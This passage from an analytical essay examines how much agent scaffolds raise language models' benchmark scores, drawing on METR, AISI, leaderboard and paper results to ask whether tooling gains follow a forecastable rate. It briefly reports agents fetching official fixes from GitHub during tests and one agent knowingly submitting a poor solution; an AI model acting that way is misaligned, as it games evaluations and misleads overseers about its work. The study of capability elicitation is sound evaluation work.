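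Even the 4-point figure may be weak evidence about elaborate scaffolds, because the two scores come from separate runs. Differences in the models, prompts, token limits or test environments could have contributed to the gap, as well as the scaffolds. A more elaborate scaffold can also lower a score. In Vals AI's later tests, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 88.6% of the tasks in the minimal scaffold and 85.8% in Claude Code.

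## The case that gains are small and shrinking

Initial training teaches a model to continue text, which prepares it poorly to work as an agent. A scaffold can make up for some of this, but developers can also train the model to do what the scaffold does, as they partly have with reasoning models. On this view, most of the elicitation gain comes from the developer's post-training, and tooling built after release can add only a little more.

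If this view is right, elaborate scaffolds should barely outscore simple ones on a well-trained model, and new scaffolds barely outscore old ones. Any remaining difference should narrow as developers train each generation of models more thoroughly for agent work.

### GPT-4 before and after OpenAI's post-training

In March 2024, METR compared the gains from a developer's post-training with the gains from scaffolds METR had built. It used four scaffolds that roughly retraced a year of its development work. The simplest gave the model a Bash shell and a Python shell and read its actions from plain text. The second switched to OpenAI's built-in format for messages and tool calls, and the third added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, web browsing and vision. In the fourth, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a copy of the model, which METR had fine-tuned on 8,947 human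 ratings, chose one.

The agents attempted 195 tasks, including programming puzzles, server repairs and science questions. In the simplest scaffold, GPT-4's success rate was 5% before post-training and 30% in the version OpenAI released in June 2023. The most elaborate scaffold raised the June version's success rate to 38%. OpenAI's post-training therefore added about three times as many percentage points as a year of scaffold work, and almost six times as much in log-odds (2.10 against 0.36). Replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in the most elaborate scaffold gave a similar gain to post-training.

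The rise from 30% to 38% was not statistically significant. Each figure had a margin of error of ±6 points. If the two errors were independent, the margin on the difference would be about 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from no gain to a gain of 16 points.

METR also tried only a limited set of techniques, and could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's public service. It expected that better elicitation could still raise performance substantially, especially on dangerous tasks unlike those OpenAI had trained for. Other choices may have exaggerated the gains. METR chose tasks partly because its agents had some success on them, which tends to widen the differences between agents. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for GPT-4 before post-training, so the 5% is probably too low and the gain credited to post-training is probably too high.

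### Product scaffolds against simple ones

By 2026, companies had put far more work into coding scaffolds than METR had in 2023. METR tested whether this work lengthened models' time horizons by running Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

Each percentage is the share of bootstrap samples, not of tasks, in which one tool gave a longer time horizon than the other. A bootstrap sample is made by drawing results at random from the original data, so that some appear more than once and others not at all. If the order keeps changing between samples, the difference is too small to tell apart from chance, and 50.7% is almost an even split. At 14.5%, Codex came out behind in about 85% of samples, so Triframe may well be better, but the usual standard for significance would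 require about 97.5%.

The percentages do not measure the size of a difference, either. Noisy data can hide a large difference, so these results do not set an upper limit on how much a product scaffold could improve performance.

Further checks support the finding. METR suspected that Claude Code needed more tokens, so it raised the budget from 8 million to 32 million, but the time horizon barely changed. Earlier trials with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max didn't show major improvements either.

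The main weakness of the comparison is that METR ran Claude Code and Codex without a user, although both are built for people who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a report offering further help, though no user was there to reply. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that minor changes, such as prompts that discourage giving up early, could make these agents moderately better. It also used GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, which may work much better in Codex. METR doubts that using GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but even a doubling would be substantial.

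Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, an open-source coding product, and repeated many of the runs with the same settings to measure how much scores vary when nothing changes. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same scaffold also altered 13%, while changing the model altered 26%.

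They ran four of the models on 445 other tasks from the benchmark. In eight of 12 comparisons between two scaffolds, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Claude Code averaged only 0.2 points more than the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. A few pairings of model and scaffold showed larger differences, but which scaffold scored higher varied by model.

Liu and Han cut off internet access during these runs because, in early trials, 71% of DeepSeek and Qwen attempts had fetched the official fix from GitHub. Doing so makes the scores more trustworthy but also removes any advantage a scaffold might gain from better web tools.

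### Newer releases around the same model

Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, come closest to measuring how fast better tooling raises a fixed model's performance. They tested one open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B, in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a command-line agent designed for Qwen models. The model attempted the same 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice with each release, for 3,500 runs in total.

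The success rate averaged 30.5% and showed no significant trend across releases (rank correlation with release order 0.21, p = 0.23). Individual releases ranged from 23% to 39%, and one of the earliest had the highest rate. Average token use rose from about 391,000 per task in the first nine releases to almost 668,000 in the latest.

Saturation can't explain this flat series, because a model that solves 30% of tasks has plenty of room to improve. But the releases cover only a few months, and a slow rise would be hard to detect with 50 tasks. The developers were also doing product work, such as security and extensions, that coding benchmarks don't measure.

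Some of the changes may have helped. Releases with more new features tended to have higher success rates, while changes to context management often coincided with drops. Ben Sghaier and colleagues traced several declines in quality to particular code changes, all of which had passed the project's automated checks. A builder who ran a benchmark after every change and discarded the harmful ones might therefore have produced a better scaffold than any of the 35.

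Liu and Han ran a smaller comparison with a stronger model. With a current release of Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the 45 hard tasks. Its score stayed within one task of that when they used a release from a year earlier, removed the file-editing tools, or removed the shell. But they calculate that with so few tasks, they would detect a difference of 13 points only about half the time. The test also pairs a new model with old tooling, and Opus 5 may not need improvements to Claude Code that would have helped a model from the year before.

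### A narrowing gap between simple and elaborate agents

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests leading models. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) tracks the gap in SWE-bench success rates between the strongest model in a simple ReAct scaffold and the strongest agent using any outside developer's scaffold. The gap was widest in late 2024, when the best scaffold raised the average success rate by "almost 40%". In AISI's most recent tests, the two rates showed signs of converging.

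AISI does not specify whether the 40% is relative or in percentage points. If the simple agent solved 33% of tasks, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did with the simple scaffold in the 2025 forecasting study, a relative gain would bring the best agent to about 46%, and a percentage-point gain would bring it to 73%.

AISI is also unsure why the lines converged. One possible cause is saturation, which shrinks percentage-point gaps near the top of a benchmark. Another is that builders need time to adapt an elaborate scaffold to a new model, while anyone can run the model in a simple loop on the day of its release. The gap may therefore look small at first and widen later.

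Log-odds help with saturation. In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected SWE-bench Verified leaderboard scores for several scaffolds run with the same models. The table gives each scaffold's gain over mini-SWE-agent in percentage points, with the gain in log-odds in brackets. "Tools" is the leaderboard's name for one of the entries.

| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Claude 4 Opus |
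|---|---|---|---|
| Score in mini-SWE-agent | 52.8% | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Gain from SWE-agent | 9.6 (0.39) | 4.1 (0.18) | Not given |
| Gain from OpenHands | 13.6 (0.57) | 5.5 (0.25) | Not given |
| Gain from Tools | 10.4 (0.43) | 7.5 (0.35) | 5.6 (0.27) |

The gains from SWE-agent and OpenHands fell by more than half between the two Sonnet models in both units, so scores getting closer to 100% doesn't explain the decline. But the three rows of gains are not independent evidence, because they all use the same mini-SWE-agent scores as a baseline. An unusually good mini-SWE-agent run for Claude 4 Sonnet would have reduced every gain in its column. The lag in building scaffolds could also have contributed to the decline.

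Hu and colleagues therefore ran their own comparison on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems on which scores are still far below the maximum. OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent fell from 6 points (18 tasks) with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 points (eight tasks) with the newer and stronger Qwen3.7-Max. If reruns vary as much as they did in Liu and Han's tests, chance would typically move each lead by about five tasks, so the fall is suggestive at best.

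The DeepSeek models followed a less regular pattern. OpenCode barely helped the weakest, DeepSeek-R1, and helped the middle models more. The strongest, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 34.3% in OpenCode and 33.7% in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues suggest that a weak model can't make good use of a complex scaffold and a strong one doesn't need it. The gain would then be largest for mid-strength models, and a forecaster who measured it on those would overestimate it for later models. The pattern may not hold outside coding, since *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* rejected its advance prediction that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold.

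### Small differences in score, large differences in tokens

Scaffolds with similar scores can use very different amounts of computation. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested two models in three open-source scaffolds. Each combination attempted the same 50 command-line tasks from the Terminal-Bench Pro benchmark, with a limit of 15 minutes per task.

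| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: success rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: success rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For a given model, the success rates differ by at most 8 points, or four tasks. Even that gap has a 95% interval from zero to 18 points. Part of the gap may come from a 40-turn limit that applied to Goose but not to OpenCode. Eight of Goose's failures with MiniMax M2.5 were runs that reached the limit.

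OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, but only slightly more turns. Vats and Golev think the causes include how much text each scaffold sends per turn and how each one counts tokens. Counting may explain much of the gap. Goose's total for Qwen works out to roughly 750 tokens a turn, compared with about 26,000 for OpenCode. In Liu and Han's tests, even mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, sent about 800 tokens of fixed instructions and tool definitions at every step, not counting any record of earlier work. Goose's figure therefore probably leaves out text that OpenCode's includes.

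Liu and Han compared costs using each model's list prices and found much smaller differences. On one model, the most expensive scaffold cost 3 to 4 times as much as the cheapest, while on others it cost less than 10% more. The extra spending on the first model did not detectably improve success.

Token use still matters to a forecaster, because a scaffold that uses fewer tokens allows longer runs or more attempts on the same budget. On a set of cyberattack tasks, AISI's best scaffold reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the tokens an unoptimised scaffold needed. A comparison that gives every agent more tokens than it can use would miss this kind of improvement.

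### What models may have absorbed

The most common explanation for small gains is that models have learned to do what scaffolds used to do for them. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) considers the hypothesis that a sufficiently capable model could work out useful procedures itself, so developers would gain little by supplying them. The paper treats this as unproven. In its tests, specialised scaffolds kept an advantage, and one small change to a general agent raised its average score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles.

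Liu and Han turned off the reasoning that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B writes before it acts, and reran it on the 45 hard tasks. Its score fell by 11 points in mini-SWE-agent, but rose by 2 points in Claude Code and 3 in OpenCode, which are more elaborate scaffolds. This would make sense if a model's own reasoning and an elaborate scaffold partly substitute for each other, so that losing one matters less when the other is present. However, 11 points is only five tasks, and the result comes from a single model.

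How stronger models behave in a simple scaffold also fits this explanation. In Hu and colleagues' runs of mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro, Qwen3.5-Plus took an average of 90 steps and read 2.3 million tokens per task. Qwen3.7-Max solved more tasks with an average of 44 steps and about 770,000 tokens. The newer model seems to choose better actions without direction from the scaffold.

Another possible cause is that developers train models inside their own scaffolds. Ben Sghaier and colleagues note that some developers, including the makers of Claude, reportedly do this. Such a model would be well matched to its developer's scaffold at release, so an outside builder would have to make up for that advantage before improving the model's performance. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Thangarajah and colleagues in which models fine-tuned on records from one scaffold lost up to 29 points when moved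 to another.

Commercial models seem much less dependent on a particular scaffold. In Liu and Han's runs, Claude Opus 5.5 did no better in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds on the hard tasks, and scored only about 2 points higher there on the larger set. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 21 of the 45 hard tasks in DeepSeek's own scaffold, about the same as in the others. Training inside one scaffold may therefore explain little of the small differences between scaffolds, unless developers now train their models in many scaffolds.

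Hu and colleagues propose a narrower explanation for the small gains. Developers have focused heavily on tasks like those in SWE-bench, and may have trained their models specifically to solve them. On ProgramBench, a newer benchmark in which the agent has to write a whole program from scratch, OpenCode outscored mini-SWE-agent by 8.8 points with Qwen3.7-Max and 7.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, though it added little with either model on SWE-bench Pro. If specific training is the cause, a small gap on a familiar coding benchmark is poor evidence about tasks that developers have not trained for, which may include many dangerous ones.

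AISI's work on cyberattacks supports this concern. Its staff spent two weeks improving a leading model's scaffold, with changes to the Bash tool, a system prompt that described known attack patterns, and a structure better suited to long tasks. The success rate rose by nearly 10 percentage points, slightly more than METR had gained for GPT-4 with a year of scaffold work. In its text, AISI describes this as a gain on its development tasks, but its chart caption lists those tasks as a separate set. If the staff tuned the scaffold on the same tasks they used to measure the gain, the true improvement is probably smaller. AISI also acknowledges that it may underestimate what models can do because it does not always build special scaffolds for its tests.

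## The case that no single rate exists

Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent had almost the same average score in Liu and Han's tests, although some models did better with one and some with the other. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a scaffold's benefit depends on the particular combination of model, scaffold and task. If they are right, the differences between models are the main finding, and an average over many models may not describe any of them.

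A simple equation makes the claim precise. On a given set of tasks, the log-odds that model m succeeds in scaffold s are:

log-odds(m, s) = μ + aₘ + bₛ + cₘₛ

Here μ is the overall average, aₘ is the model's general strength, bₛ is what the scaffold adds to every model, and cₘₛ is the interaction specific to that model and scaffold. A forecast that uses a single rate of tooling progress includes b but leaves out c. If c is as large as b, a forecaster who knows that a new scaffold adds 0.4 on average can't tell whether it will add 1 to a given model or subtract 0.2. *MedicalHarness* (2026) also includes variation between repeated runs, which can't be separated from c when each pair has only one score.

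Large interactions between model and scaffold are plausible because a scaffold often works by making up for a model's particular weakness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) found that Kimi did best in the openJiuwen scaffold on all three benchmarks because openJiuwen catches a type of error that Kimi often makes. A model that rarely makes such errors would gain less from the same scaffold. For the Claude, GPT, GLM and DeepSeek models, the best scaffold changed from one benchmark to another.

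### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Gundlach and colleagues analyzed 18 models using data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of agents on tasks such as web browsing, scientific coding and customer service. HAL typically runs a model on each benchmark in two scaffolds. One is a generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code, and the other is usually a specialist scaffold for that benchmark.

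Gundlach and colleagues found that switching to a specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost in the most extreme cases. They estimate that better algorithms cut the price of a given level of performance about tenfold a year, so such a switch is worth roughly two years of algorithmic progress.

They also used a regression to compare how much models and scaffolds matter. The first version predicted the log-odds of success from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, and explained about half the variation in scores (adjusted R² of 0.519). Adding a term for each scaffold improved the fit more than adding a term for each model.

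This result shows that scaffolds affect performance, but it can't show that their effects differ between models, because the regression estimates one effect per scaffold and has no term for c. Holding cost constant may also hide part of the difference between models, since stronger models tend to cost more to run.

Comparing each model's results across scaffolds shows that a scaffold's effect can depend on the model. On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to Hugging Face's Open Deep Research scaffold helped some models and hurt others. Any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order, compared with 50% if the rankings were unrelated. But on ScienceAgentBench, the specialist scaffold made models consistently more accurate and cheaper. Across all the benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues counted roughly as many uniform improvements as mixed ones, so an average would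 have worked reasonably well about half the time.

Whether model and scaffold interact can also depend on the unit of measurement. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites HAL scores on a 50-task version of SWE-bench Verified. Moving from SWE-agent to the generalist scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 percentage points, which shows no interaction, but in log-odds GPT-5 lost more (1.83, against 1.42 for Sonnet).

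None of these comparisons measures a rate. Gundlach and colleagues write that "there isn't enough longitudinal data here to make empirical claims" about how scaffolds have improved.

### How well a ranking survives a change of scaffold

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, estimated the interaction directly from almost 30,000 HAL runs. Their data cover 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. They define inter-scaffold reliability, which measures how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models:

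ρ = (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/n) / (σ²ₘ + σ²ₘₜ/n + σ²ₘₛ + σ²ₑ/n)

Here σ²ₘ is the variance between models, σ²ₘₜ is the variance in how well each model suits particular tasks, σ²ₘₛ is the variance of the interaction c, σ²ₑ is the remaining variance, and n is the number of tasks. A value near 1 means the scaffolds rank models in the same order.

The estimates range from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web, a web-browsing benchmark, to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. They are imprecise because HAL has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark. For example, the 95% interval for Online-Mind2Web runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

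More tasks would barely help, because averaging over them doesn't reduce the interaction variance. In a related calculation, Hardy and colleagues found that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most 0.10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Testing more scaffolds would reduce the remaining uncertainty.

A low reliability doesn't necessarily mean a large interaction, because the formula also gives a low value when models are so close in strength that a small disturbance can reorder them. This may explain why the two HAL analyses seem to disagree about CORE-Bench Hard. Gundlach and colleagues found that models ranked in roughly opposite orders under CORE-Agent and Claude Code, but HAL's Claude Code runs use Claude models, which are probably closer in strength than the full set.

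The formula also leaves out b, because a scaffold that helps every model equally doesn't change their ranking. A forecaster could therefore predict the average gain from new tooling fairly well even if the ranking is unreliable.

### One interaction, worked through

In *Coding Agents Have Converged*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed 134 public submissions to SWE-bench Verified without running any models. Only 61 submissions named a single usable model. For models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median gap between the best and worst scaffold was 78 of the 500 tasks, or 15.6 percentage points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and solved between 168 and 317 tasks depending on the scaffold, a spread of 29.8 points. The top 30 submissions overall differed by only 8.8 points.

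To test whether a scaffold's benefit depends on the model, Liu and colleagues compared a scaffold's lead with one model to its lead with another. A scaffold from the software company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude 4 Sonnet. A forecaster who expected the newer model to gain as much as the older one would have overestimated its gain by 44 tasks, or 8.8 percentage points.

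Liu and colleagues resampled the 500 tasks 100,000 times to test whether the choice of tasks could explain such a difference. The 44-task interaction had a p-value of 0.0035 after correction for multiple tests, and six of the nine interactions they tested were significant.

The percentage scale may account for some of the 44 tasks, because the newer model had less room to improve. It can't explain why the better scaffold sometimes changes from one model to another, since converting the scores to log-odds changes the size of a lead but not which scaffold is ahead. The EPAM and Agentless scaffolds, for example, switched rank between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with a swing of 75.5 tasks.

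The p-values also treat each submission as fixed. The 95-task lead uses the average of three EPAM submissions. Using only the weakest would reduce the lead to 30 tasks and change the sign of the interaction. But when Liu and colleagues used the best submission for each pair instead of the average, five of the nine interactions remained significant.

An equation without interactions between scaffolds and models, fitted to 20 of the scores, explained 98.9% of their variation. This is weak evidence against the tests' result, because the equation needs 16 adjustable numbers to cover ten scaffolds and seven models. With only 20 scores to fit, it would look accurate even if interactions were fairly large.

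The main limitation is that teams chose their own combinations of scaffold and model, tuned them together and put in different amounts of work. The submissions also date from 2023 to 2025, so some of the variation within one model may be ordinary progress in tooling, as we would expect if the rate were steady.

### Terminal-Bench and CORE-Bench

*How good is your harness?* statistically separated the effects of models and scaffolds on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0. Choosing the best scaffold gave about as large a gain as choosing the best model, and some scaffolds worked better with some models than with others.

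*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) cites official scores in which the same scaffold change helped two models by different amounts. Replacing Terminus-2 with Terminus-Kira raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 62.9% to 74.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 68.5% to 74.8%. In log-odds, Opus gained 0.55 and Gemini 0.31. A forecast based on the average gain would correctly predict that both models improve, but it would be too low for Opus and too high for Gemini.

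Time limits can cause some of these apparent mismatches. *Benchmarks as Software*, which corrected defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, reports that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered its accuracy by up to 29.9 points. A larger budget for each task closed the gap, so the model could solve the tasks in either scaffold but ran out of time in Terminus-2.

The contrast between models is largest on CORE-Bench. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a corrected version with 39 tasks. In the last column, the Claude models run in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 runs in Codex.

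| Model | CORE-Agent | OpenCode | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1% | 82.1% | 89.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

With Opus 4.6, CORE-Agent beat OpenCode by 18 points, but with GPT-5.4 it lost by 33. The comparison is less exact because the runs used different reasoning settings. For example, GPT-5.4 ran at medium in CORE-Agent and high in OpenCode. That difference probably explains little of the 33-point gap, because GPT-5.4 solved only one more task at high than at medium in Codex.

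A possible cause, based on the run logs, is that GPT-5.4 read 56% of its answers from images of figures in CORE-Agent, but only 1% in Codex. Agents sometimes did this after abandoning the paper's original code, and in those cases they succeeded only about half the time. CORE-Agent seems to have led GPT-5.4 to use a poor strategy that Opus 4.6 used less often.

The best scaffold also changed between two successive versions of Claude. Claude Code beat CORE-Agent by three tasks with Opus 4.5 and lost by three with Opus 4.6. Either gap could be due to chance, and both models had extended reasoning in Claude Code but not in CORE-Agent. Still, the reversal shows the risk of assuming that a gain measured with one version will hold for the next.

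Two scaffolds can also get the same score by solving different tasks. Opus 4.5 solved 82.1% of the 39 tasks with either CORE-Agent or OpenCode, but the outcomes differed on 12 of them. Choosing the best scaffold for each task after the fact would have given both Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 perfect scores. Some of that improvement is luck, since rerunning a single scaffold also changes which tasks an agent solves. Still, an evaluator who used only one scaffold would probably miss some tasks that the model can do.

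The type of task matters too. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared four models in their developers' scaffolds and in mini-SWE-agent on three kinds of software work. The developers' scaffolds added only 1.5 to 5.5 points overall. Switching Claude Opus 4.7 from mini-SWE-agent to Claude Code added 3 points overall, but its score rose from 38.6% to 48.6% on restructuring code and fell from 43.3% to 38.5% on writing tests. Chance may account for part of this contrast, since there were only 70 restructuring tasks and 90 test-writing tasks, each attempted three times.

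### Testing every model in every scaffold

Experiments that run every model in every scaffold avoid the problem of teams choosing which model to pair with which scaffold. Zhang and colleagues ran each of three models twice in each of three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The improved scaffold compressed the context and retried failed tool calls. The full scaffold also checked the agent's work at every step and could return to an earlier state.

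| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% | 13.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% | 8.5 |

The scaffolds ranked in the same order for all three models. Their average effects account for about 88% of the variation in the nine scores, compared with 9% for interactions and 3% for the models. Zhang and colleagues argue that interactions are too large to ignore because changing the scaffold reversed the order of two models in six of nine possible comparisons. But the models' order changed easily because they were almost tied, with averages between 57.2% and 59.0%.

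A forecast of 10 points, the average gain, for every model would have been off by 3 points for GLM-5.1 and 1.5 for each of the other two. That is fairly accurate, but the conditions favoured it. Zhang and colleagues chose closely matched models and designed each scaffold as an improvement on the previous one, whereas scaffolds from competing teams differ in more ways.

*The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models with five scaffolds on 156 cases about banking rules. The choice of scaffold made a clear difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash (p = 0.003) but no detectable difference for the newer DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (p = 0.92). These two results don't prove that the scaffold's effect differs between the models. The direct test for an interaction gave p = 0.07, which is suggestive but misses the usual 0.05 threshold.

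Small tests can easily exaggerate how much a scaffold's effect depends on the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), a scaffold that included solved examples was among the best for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the second worst for Claude Haiku 4.5. But each pairing of model and scaffold attempted only 15 tasks, and the variation from a single trial was about as large as the differences between scaffolds.

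*When Agents Fail* (2026) suggests how an average can remain useful. Changing the scaffold could reverse model rankings within a benchmark, but the combined results still supported choosing one scaffold for all models. Once the model was known, its own results were a better guide than the average.

### A ceiling over many scaffolds

Even large interactions between models and scaffolds don't rule out a steady rate. Someone trying to get the most from a model can ignore scaffolds that make it worse, so the relevant score for safety is the best one with any available scaffold. Suppose one new scaffold raises model A's score by 10 points and lowers model B's by 10, while another does the reverse. The average effect of each scaffold is zero, but each model's best score rises by 10 points.

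This ceiling could rise smoothly even if nobody could predict which scaffold would raise it next. Suppose scaffold design never improves and a model's scores in different scaffolds are random draws from a normal distribution. The 29.8-point spread across nine scaffolds for Claude 3.5 Sonnet implies a standard deviation of about 10 points. Doubling the number of scaffolds to 18 would then raise the expected best score by about 3.4 points, and doubling it again would add about 3.0. If the number of scaffolds doubled every year, the ceiling would rise at an almost steady rate, and faster if designs also improved.

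Automated search could also make it easier to find scaffolds that suit a given model. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a method that searches for better scaffold code. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its agents scored 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6, the second-best result for that model, and 37.6% with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, the best result for Haiku. If such a search works for most models, a mismatch with existing scaffolds may delay a model's gain rather than prevent it.

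The best of many scores is biased because it favours lucky runs as well as good scaffolds. Its growth also depends on how many people keep trying new scaffolds with the same model after its developer has replaced it. To measure a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running it in several scaffolds and taking the best result. Repeating this on one model every few months, with fresh runs to confirm each new best score, would show whether that maximum rises at a steady rate.

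## What leaderboards show when the model is held fixed

A record of one model's scores with successive scaffolds would test all three views directly. The scores might rise at a steady rate in log-odds, which a forecaster could extrapolate. Each new scaffold might instead add less than the last, or the rate might vary so widely between models and benchmarks that no single rate would work for all of them. Nobody has deliberately kept such a record, but public leaderboards contain parts of one because companies resubmit their agents as they improve them.

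### Three submissions from EPAM

To build a series from a leaderboard, a forecaster selects the entries that use exactly the same version of a model, sorts them by date, and drops any that don't beat every earlier score. The remaining scores form a running best, which estimates the best performance anyone could get from the model at each date. The forecaster then converts the scores to log-odds, fits a straight line, and checks the line against a later score left out of the fit.

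EPAM's agent is the clearest case on SWE-bench Verified. Liu and colleagues list three submissions that pair it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and solve 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks. Martinez and Franch (2025) note in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* that EPAM puts version dates in the names of its entries, such as 29 October 2024 and 19 February 2025. These appear to be the dates of the first and last of the three versions. The middle version seems to date from 12 December 2024, though the evidence for that date is weaker.

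| Version | Tasks solved | Success rate | Log-odds | Yearly rate since previous version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2024 | 198 | 39.6% | −0.42 | |
| 12 December 2024 | 277 | 55.4% | 0.22 | 5.3 |
| 19 February 2025 | 314 | 62.8% | 0.52 | 1.6 |

A line fitted to all three scores rises by 2.9 in log-odds a year, enough to take a model from 30% to 89% in twelve months. But the linear trend fails the check, because a line through the first two scores forecasts 386 solved tasks for February 2025, 72 more than the agent solved.

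The slowdown doesn't depend on the exact date of the middle version, because any date before mid-January 2025 means that progress slowed. A mid-January date would put the three scores on a straight line. Chance is unlikely to explain either rise. With 500 tasks, each log-odds value has a standard error of about 0.09, and the smaller rise is 0.31.

### Two models with one name

EPAM's series may not hold the model fixed. Anthropic has released two models called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the second on 22 October 2024, a week before the date of EPAM's first version. Anthropic reviewed SWE-bench attempts and reports that the updated model corrects its own mistakes more often than older models. In Anthropic's scaffold, the updated model scored 49% and the original 33%, a difference of 0.67 in log-odds.

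The new weights could explain all of EPAM's first gain of 0.64 if the October agent used the original model and the December agent used the update. In that case, only the later rise of 37 tasks would be evidence about tooling. But EPAM may just as well have used the update from the start. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which records exact version numbers, lists the updated model at 38.0%, close to EPAM's first score.

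The SWE-bench labels don't establish whether two entries used the same model version. Liu and colleagues found date suffixes in only some model tags, so they standardised the names by hand. *What's in a Benchmark?* (Martinez and Franch, 2026) ignores minor versions.

A forecaster who wants to be sure which model was used could start from Anthropic's own score of 49%. This excludes EPAM's first score, which was no higher. The running best is then 49%, 55.4% and 62.8%, and its log-odds rise at 1.8 a year between the first two scores and 1.6 a year between the last two. Extending the first rate to February 2025 predicts 319 solved tasks, and EPAM solved 314. This is the best evidence on SWE-bench for a steady rate of improvement.

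The smooth line comes from choosing two companies' scores out of many. The forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues, also from February 2025, already listed an agent that reached 62.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so EPAM's 62.8% improved on other teams' work by about three tasks. With every team included, the best score to date probably made a large jump and then a very small one.

Most other scores lack dates. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 33.6% in SWE-agent and 53.6% in a scaffold called PatchPilot, without saying when each team ran its test. Liu and colleagues found GPT-4o paired with six scaffolds, whose scores differ by up to 78 tasks, but their analysis doesn't put the scores in chronological order. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists the exact version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, with a score of 29.8% from a single run.

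### What happens after builders move on

Martinez and Franch's second count, on 18 September 2025, found 133 entries on SWE-bench Verified, up from 79 in late May. Fifteen entries used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as their only model, and the highest score among them was still the 62.8% that EPAM reached in February. If the best score had kept rising by 1.7 log-odds a year, it would have reached about 82% by September.

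Builders had switched to newer models. EPAM's agent scored 76.8% in August 2025 with Claude 4 Sonnet. An agent from the coding company Refact.ai solved 352 tasks, or 70.4%, in May 2025, according to *Refact.ai is now the #1 open-source AI Agent on SWE-bench* (Vakhreev, 2025). In June it scored 74.4% after Claude 4 Sonnet replaced its earlier main model, so the four-point gain reflects both a better model and any changes to the scaffold.

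Statisticians call a series like this censored, because observation ends before the process does. Seven months without a new record could mean that people kept trying to improve Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score and failed, or that they stopped trying. The estimated rate of improvement therefore depends largely on the end date a forecaster chooses. From October 2024 to February 2025, the running best that starts at 49% rises at a rate of 1.7 in log-odds a year. If the period is extended to September 2025, with the record unchanged, the average rate falls to 0.6.

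The higher figure covers a period when companies were competing to improve the model, while the lower one includes months when few had a reason to. Neither is a forecast for a stolen model whose new owner could not get a better one and kept working on it.

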